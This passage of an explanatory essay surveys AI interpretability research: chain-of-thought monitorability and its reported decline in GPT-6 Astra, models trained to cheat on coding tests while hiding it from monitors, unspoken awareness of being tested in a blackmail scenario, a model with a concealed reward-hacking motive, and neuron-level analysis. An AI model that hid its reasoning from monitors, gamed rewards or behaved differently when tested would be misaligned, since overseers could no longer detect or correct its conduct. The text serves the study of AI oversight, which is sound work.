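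Some questions are harder to test this way. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved differently because it recognized, but didn't mention, that it was being tested. There may be no simple edit to the prompt that removes the suspicion and changes nothing else.

In the hospital example, the system might say that it chose doxycycline because of the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor can delete the allergy from a copy of the record and run the system again. If it now recommends amoxicillin, that supports the explanation, but the doctor would have expected that result anyway. Suppose the system says instead that it chose doxycycline because the patient's ward nearly always uses it, which few doctors would guess. If changing only the ward's name changes the recommended drug, for this patient and for others, the doctor has learned something from the explanation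 that the recommendation alone did not show.

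## GPT-6 Astra and the reasoning that models write down

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and may be unable to solve a hard problem without it. This makes the chain of thought better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a justification given on request, which comes afterward and so cannot have affected the answer. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that this evidence had become much weaker in its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

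### Text as working memory

An ordinary language model runs through its layers once for each piece of text it writes, which limits how much it can work out in a single step. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one pass, so they write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step.

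Suppose the hospital's system has to set an infusion pump for a patient who weighs 64 kg and needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute. The bag holds 400 milligrams in 250 millilitres. The system writes that the patient needs 320 micrograms a minute, which is 19.2 milligrams an hour. It then divides by the bag's concentration, 1.6 milligrams per millilitre, and answers 12 millilitres an hour. If the system relies on the written figure, a doctor who changes 19.2 to 38.4 and lets it continue should get 24 millilitres an hour. If the system had instead written a justification after its answer, editing that justification would not change the answer.

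A system that could do the whole sum in one step might still answer 12 after the edit, because it didn't need the text. Written reasoning therefore reveals the most on tasks that are too hard to do in one step. Even then, the model has to write down the intermediate results, but not necessarily why it computed them.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called written reasoning a new opportunity for AI safety, because people can monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile, and they recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The paper's many signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

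### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect properties of the model's behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, proposed a way to measure it. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers already know the right answer, so they can score the monitor.

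The tests come in three types. In an intervention test, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, for example on a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something a program can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

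The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag. Suppose a hint influenced 50 of 100 answers. A monitor that flags 40 of those 50, and 5 of the other 50, scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything would catch all 50 real cases but score zero, and tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

A score also depends on the monitor, because a stronger one might find evidence that a weaker one overlooked. A low score therefore does not prove that the text lacks the evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and final output, or everything. It reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions alone. For example, if a model does badly on a test, its actions may not show whether it tried and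 failed or deliberately held back.

### The fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Sol also served as the monitor. When it read only the chains of thought, it scored lower on Astra's than on its own for most chain lengths. Sol may be better at interpreting its own style, which would exaggerate the difference.

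Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less than Sol. Its chains of thought were empty or nearly empty more often, and they often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three sets of tests.

In two other sets it did not. One of them, "Patient opinion", consists of health questions. The researchers' intervention changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked unrelated to the intervention. But Astra acknowledged the intervention in its final answers more often than Sol did. A doctor who read only the chain of thought could therefore miss an influence that was easier to see in the answer.

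Wording also made a difference. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the restriction. OpenAI does not treat Astra's descriptions as proof of deliberate concealment.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, bases the finding on tests in which the model was explicitly asked to evade monitoring, whereas the results above come from tests in which nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps and its ability, on simpler tasks, to shape its written reasoning when told to.

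OpenAI released the model anyway, because other tests suggested that it misbehaved less. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. These counts include only what the monitor noticed, and subtler misbehaviour, unlike deleting data, may not be visible without reasoning text.

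The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and by then an OpenAI employee, as "deeply worried" by the trend. He wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

### Hard tasks still need writing

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could do long reasoning in secret. The researchers gave it a programming task and told it to solve an unrelated maths problem at the same time without a monitor noticing. They chose problems that normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve. Under these conditions, Astra solved some problems that Sol nearly always failed. But a monitor that could see everything and was looking for unrelated maths always detected the work.

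OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. If so, a harmful plan that requires long reasoning should leave visible traces. But the test covers only mathematics, and the monitor knew what kind of thing to look for. The conclusion is also useful only for tasks that Astra can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are far fewer of those than there used to be.

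### Time horizons without written reasoning

Researchers measure this change with a time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person would need for it. They make the model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-minute horizon solves about half of the problems that take a skilled person four minutes. It usually solves shorter problems and fails longer ones.

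*Think Fast* (June 2026) used more than 30,000 questions and found that this horizon was doubling about once a year and exceeded three minutes for GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that the institute measured a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra on problems from mathematics competitions. At the earlier rate, this more than eightfold increase, or about three doublings, would have taken about three years.

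The institute cautions that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. Competition mathematics may also be unusual, and these tests do not show how much medical or legal work a model can do without writing down its reasoning.

If the result did carry over to medicine, Astra might be able to choose an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia without writing anything down, since a doctor makes that choice in much less than half an hour. Any reasoning it wrote before answering could then be no more reliable than a justification after the fact. For a treatment plan that takes a team of specialists a day to prepare, the model would probably still need to write down intermediate results.

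### Recurrent depth

Days before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a design in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text. The extra passes let the model compute more without producing text that people can read. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

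Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, considers the reaction overblown. The model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs the same 22 layers twice, which makes it 44 layers deep. An ordinary model with 44 separate layers would also run all of them between one word and the next. By his reasoning, people who worry about repeated layers should worry just as much about any deeper model. But repetition adds depth without adding parameters, and in some models the operator can increase the number of passes after training.

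OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues also criticized the report. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the design to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain why Astra can control its written reasoning better. That statement does not cover how much Astra can do without any written reasoning.

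Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of repetition directly. They used Ouro, a family of small open models that let researchers choose the number of passes. In some tests, they put the correct answer in the prompt as the user's guess, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it.

Their score accounts for answers a model might have found by itself. If a model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% of the time with it, at least half of its successes with the guess are due to the guess, so a monitor should flag at least half of them. A monitor that flags only a quarter scores 50%.

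When Wang and colleagues told the smaller Ouro model not to mention the guess, increasing the passes from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score fell less on engineering questions. On the other five kinds of task, the scores from reading the chain of thought stayed fairly stable. Wang and colleagues also compared several looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were less monitorable overall.

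These models have only 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, and eight passes is twice their normal setting, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in Astra. But they make it unlikely that recurrent depth always ruins monitorability.

Two months after the release, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported more generally that some architectural changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning, but so does lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. A model can gain more control over its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want, or through training on text written by other models. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

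This partly supports critics of recurrent depth, because architecture does matter. But banning the design would not solve the problem if better prediction has the same effect, because developers are unlikely to stop improving prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and calls on all the leading companies to publish their models' perplexities alongside the time horizons they reach without written reasoning.

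### Finding the steps that matter

A long chain of thought is useful only if the reader can tell which parts of it influenced the answer. Du and colleagues, whose geometry example appeared in the first section, define the importance of a step as its "advantage":

advantage = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it.

In the geometry example, the remark about the coordinates had an advantage of 0.42. Du and colleagues estimated the advantage of each step in small Qwen3 models' solutions to 180 mathematics problems. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

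Few steps were consequential, but solutions to the hardest competition problems nearly always contained at least one, while many solutions to easy problems contained none. This fits the idea that models depend on their text mainly when a task is hard. However, a low advantage does not prove that the model could have managed without writing. A step can have a low advantage because the model would have reached the same intermediate result by another route, even if it had to write out one of those routes.

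Training a language model to find the consequential steps greatly improved its performance on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, bringing it close to the best achievable score. In correct solutions, even the trained model found only a small fraction of those steps. This is a problem for inspection because most of what a doctor reads from a good system will end in a sensible recommendation.

### Training for monitorability

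Punishing a model in training whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating may teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it. Google examined this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. While the training acted on the model's written thoughts, signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26% and words about cheating in its thoughts fell by 61%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the thoughts, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

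Developers try not to grade chains of thought during training, but OpenAI has done so by accident. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely but not completely reassuring.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train a model without using a monitor. They reward a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. The model writes several chains for the same prompt, and the researchers compare how probable an output is after the chain that led to it with its average probability after all the chains.

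Suppose the hospital's system writes four chains for one patient and answers "doxycycline" after the first. That answer has a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.4, so the first chain's reward is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.4), or about 1.2 bits. For longer answers, the researchers divide the result by the answer's length. If the answer is equally probable after every chain, the reward is zero, because reading the chain does not help predict the answer.

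The method focuses on the least informative chains. It also penalizes the model for changing the outputs that follow a given chain, so that it cannot easily invent a private code in which harmless words stand for something else. The method uses no monitor, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to fool.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter reasoning. On difficult science questions, this training lowered the reasoning's average rating for coverage and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

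In a second experiment, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating at first. After the new training it caught 37.4%, though it still missed most cases, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% of honest solutions. Rewarding the model just for longer chains of thought had almost no effect.

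In principle, a chain that only stated the answer would also earn a high reward, since it would make the answer easy to predict. The improved coverage ratings suggest that the chains in the first experiment did more than that. It is less clear whether the method works on a model like Astra, which can do much more without writing. Rewarding informative text may lead such a model to write more, but it does not make the model's answers depend on what it writes. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to produce convincing reasoning while keeping the ability to conceal the rest.

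### Disclosure by developers

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish regular measurements, and they chose five disclosures from 21 candidates. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to the full chains of thought and to relevant details of the model's architecture. Developers would also report how legible the reasoning is, how well it does on tests of faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much better the monitor performs when it reads the chain of thought as well as the actions.

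The argument over recurrent depth shows why the first item is needed. Outsiders had to rely on a press report and OpenAI's replies to it, and Davies and Bearman note that the company has not categorically confirmed the design. Access to the reasoning text was also limited, because users normally see only a summary, and the AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

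An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none of them reports all five measurements, but that each measurement has been reported by at least one developer, so the proposal looks feasible. Companies are hard to compare for now because each uses its own tests. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models but still legible, and outsiders can't tell whether its decline is larger or smaller than Astra's.

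Publishing the measurements could also help companies that want to preserve monitorability but fear falling behind competitors that don't, though the evidence for this is weaker. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI did report the decline, drew heavy criticism for it, and released the model within days. Davies and Bearman concede that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough.

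The Stack reports that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, has called for companies to agree on shared limits. OpenAI has also promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models remain safe in unfamiliar situations. It is investigating alternatives such as monitoring a model's activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything down.

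## Natural language autoencoders: translating internal states into text

Activations are hard to read because they have no labels. Training produces an enormous number of regularities, and someone who inspected the network might find the equivalent of "if patterns 311 and 4,052 are both active, pattern 90 becomes slightly more likely". They would have to work out what all three patterns stood for to understand the rule. Cyc avoided this problem because people named each concept as they entered it. Some people conclude that a system that learns for itself can never be transparent to its operators.

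A language model can write the labels instead of people. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described how they had trained one to do this. An autoencoder is a pair of programs, one that compresses something and one that rebuilds it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is a short passage of English.

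### How the method works

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation (here, the whole list of numbers that one layer produces at one token) and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. The researchers treat a description as good if the rebuilt list is close to the original.

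Training reduces the reconstruction error, or loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original list and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. The bars mean the sum of the squared differences at each position. For example, if the original list were 0.6 and 0.8 and the reconstructor produced 0.8 and 0.6, the error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

To judge whether an error is small, the researchers compare it with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

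variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from guessing the average)

The score is the fraction of variance that the descriptions explain, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.4 and using the descriptions gave an error of 0.08, the score would be 0.8.

Training adjusts the reconstructor's parameters directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to good reconstructions.

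A description can score well without making sense to a person. In some early experiments, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. An untrained verbalizer also wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

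After the warm start, the descriptions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in a single layer. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%, so even the best descriptions miss about a fifth of the variance. Because of the warm start, the descriptions also begin as one model's guesses about what happens inside another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they did not study carefully.

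The researchers also tested whether the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. They used cases where they knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested, but sometimes only slightly. In one classification test, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%.

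### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian. When the researchers ran the verbalizer over the prompt, the descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, and presented the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. These references started before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne", so the mention of vodka was probably not the clue.

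The researchers then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, respectively. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming foreign languages at random.

This pattern suggested that the switching came from training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, such as Russian. A model that learned from many such pairs would do better if it could guess the user's original language from faint clues in the English. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data. Only retraining the model without them could show for certain that they caused the switching, but the descriptions had led to a specific and correct prediction about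 the training data.

Nobody had to think to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This partly overcomes a weakness of reading on request, which works only when somebody knows what to request. A verbalizer's description of the pneumonia model's activations might mention asthma before any doctor thought of it. But somebody still has to choose which conversations to examine, and in this case the Russian reply was strange enough to attract attention by itself.

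### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something that affects the model's behaviour, changing it should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit several times.

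The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a list of numbers representing the change from rabbit to mouse. They multiplied this list by a chosen strength, added it to the model's activation at the line break and let the model continue.

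When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at a different layer. Replacing the whole activation with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used a layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

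The rhyme test has another weakness. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user requested an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of that line. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit had not added any number or the word "odd". However, small changes to the prompt could reverse the original behaviour, and it did not seem to occur at all in the public version of the model.

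### Unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well because it recognizes them as tests. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which Claude could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

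To measure how common this is, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the description of each one. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

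Nobody can directly check whether the model "suspected" it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect such a suspicion. Measured awareness rose when they shifted the model's activations in the direction associated with being tested, and fell when they shifted them the opposite way. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. In all 11, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

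These results are much more reliable for comparing tests than as absolute percentages, because the percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled. If signs of awareness appeared at 1% of tokens, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 39% of conversations, while sampling 10 would flag about 10%. In the blackmail test, the measure also found less awareness than the model stated openly, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside those open statements did not mention a test, and the researchers do not know why.

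### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training) share 52 odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it did. An AI investigator then had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviour: the model was exploiting known errors in how reward models score answers.

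The investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had natural language autoencoders but not the training data. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. In a typical success, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found an autoencoder description of this as a known bias of reward models.

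Most attempts still failed, and the method depends on choosing the right layer. Text from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not the motive. The autoencoders also did little to help the investigator find more of the odd behaviours. When the investigator could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, it did well without the autoencoders.

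The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters also contained knowledge of the invented study. Its descriptions may have reflected that knowledge as well as the activation it was given. This doesn't matter much to an investigator who only wants to know whether the model has learned about the study, but it makes a description weaker evidence that the model was using the knowledge when it produced the activation.

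### False details and truer themes

The verbalizer often confabulates. In the rhyme example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but they have no such text for checking claims about the model's thinking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore studied the claims they could check. They had Haiku 4.5 extract claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the model had read. General themes were right more often than specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty, then cite a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Like this one, most false claims were related to the text.

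When the researchers compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens in a passage, they also found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims appearing at only one. They recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes and treating isolated details with suspicion. But neighbouring activations have much in common, so the verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at each of them, which makes repetition weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

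The reconstructor can also be used to check claims. If a claim reflects what is in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Deleting a false but related claim also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, possibly because a wrong detail can still carry useful information. If the verbalizer tends to name the same Korean king whenever a text is about the Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty, so training doesn't penalize the error. This would fit the finding that false claims remained about as common throughout training.

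If the two models can share a convention like that, they might also develop a code that people cannot read. For example, the order of the paragraphs could give the reconstructor information that the words do not. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, changes that should destroy such a code but keep the meaning. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing their contradictions, reduced it more, but those changes also remove information. The researchers found little sign of a hidden code, though they think one would probably develop with enough further training. The quality of the writing had already declined steadily.

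### Checking a claim about the model's thinking

Suppose the hospital attaches a verbalizer to its system. At the word "doxycycline", its description mentions a 60-year-old patient, a penicillin allergy and a ward that usually prescribes doxycycline. The doctor can check the age and the allergy against the record. If the patient is 45, the description is wrong about the age, but that error doesn't show whether the ward affected the recommendation. The activation might contain information about the ward's habits, or the verbalizer might have added them because they often appear with the other details.

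One way to check the descriptions is to use a method that doesn't share the verbalizer's weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a case in which Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491. They had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A trace of the network, made with the method that revealed Claude's two paths for addition, confirmed this. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the original problem, and this early answer influenced the output more strongly than the tool's result did.

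The descriptions in that case also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive anyone. The trace supports the account of the calculation, but this judgment about intent rests on the descriptions alone.

The hospital could test this explanation as it would any other, most directly by changing the ward in the record and seeing whether the drug changes. A verbalizer helps mainly because it can suggest changes the doctor wouldn't have thought of. If changing the ward has no effect, the description may still be accurate, because a system can represent the ward's habits without using them.

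A description could also leave out something important because the model cannot put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

A verbalizer gives an open-ended description of an activation, while an activation oracle answers a particular question about it, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answers. One common training set uses activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction determined what the model would do.

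An oracle is more convenient for a doctor who has a specific worry, but it can guess a plausible answer from the question itself. If someone asks whether the model took a user for a Russian speaker, the oracle might answer "yes" because the question suggests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. When they asked one about a request to bypass an electronic lock, it invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

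Verbalizers also produce a lot of text. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words. At 238 words a minute, reading them nonstop would take about 11 days. Another model can search or summarize the descriptions, but generating them also takes a lot of computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of conversations much longer than this. Training is demanding too. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

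The Jacobian lens is much simpler. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a large body of text and uses the average to convert an activation into a list of related words. For the carrot couplet, it might list "rabbit", but it could not write a sentence about the plan. It applies one fixed calculation at each layer, which leaves much less room for fabrication. Some positions add noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and computes a separate table for each group. It mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

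### The dispute over full understanding

None of these tools explains how the network's parts produce its behaviour, which was the original aim of much of this research. The two teams that have moved away from that aim give practical reasons. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where a simple adjustment to the activations worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda describes the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead". Nanda's team now judges its methods by how well they perform on tasks connected to safety, rather than by how much of the network they explain.

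Anthropic's change a year later was partly a response to models becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, which makes it more urgent to read activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

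Critics of this turn think researchers are giving up too early. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argues that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that methods judged only by results have to compete with methods that take fewer resources and never look inside the model, so research that improves understanding loses out. Its example is natural language autoencoders, which are supposed to monitor a model's thinking but can describe thinking that never happened, and which don't show which part of an activation led to a description. The second complaint is correct, but the language-switching case shows that a tool can lead researchers to a real fault without explaining the mechanism behind it.

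Cammarata rejects the pessimism about full understanding. Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because some seemed to combine unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Cammarata helped find the circuit used to introduce this idea and now argues that its discoverers misread it. In Cammarata's view, most apparent mixtures grow out of a single concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

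Two later studies support parts of this argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that they could switch off all but the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So a fact such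 as Vienna being the capital of Austria may be readable even if it isn't stored in any one place in the network.

The difficulty is how many neurons a person would have to read. At 320 neurons per layer, a 40-layer model would require reading 12,800 for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that each token needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to trace even if their neurons are just as readable.

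testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results apply to models whose designs are secret. The essay also recalls that one purpose of the field was to anticipate problems in situations that nobody had seen. A description of a neuron comes from the texts on which people have observed it, and may not predict what the neuron does on a very different one.

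Researchers can use individual neurons without fully understanding the network. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a crawl like GPTKB's could miss it.

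## AlphaZero and the grandmasters: teaching people what a machine has learned

Translating a system's internal states into English works best when English already has words for what they represent. But a system that outperforms people may have learned things that no person knows. Chess is a good place to look for such knowledge, because centuries of recorded games show roughly what people understand, and the best programs are far stronger than any human player.

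AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first posted in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

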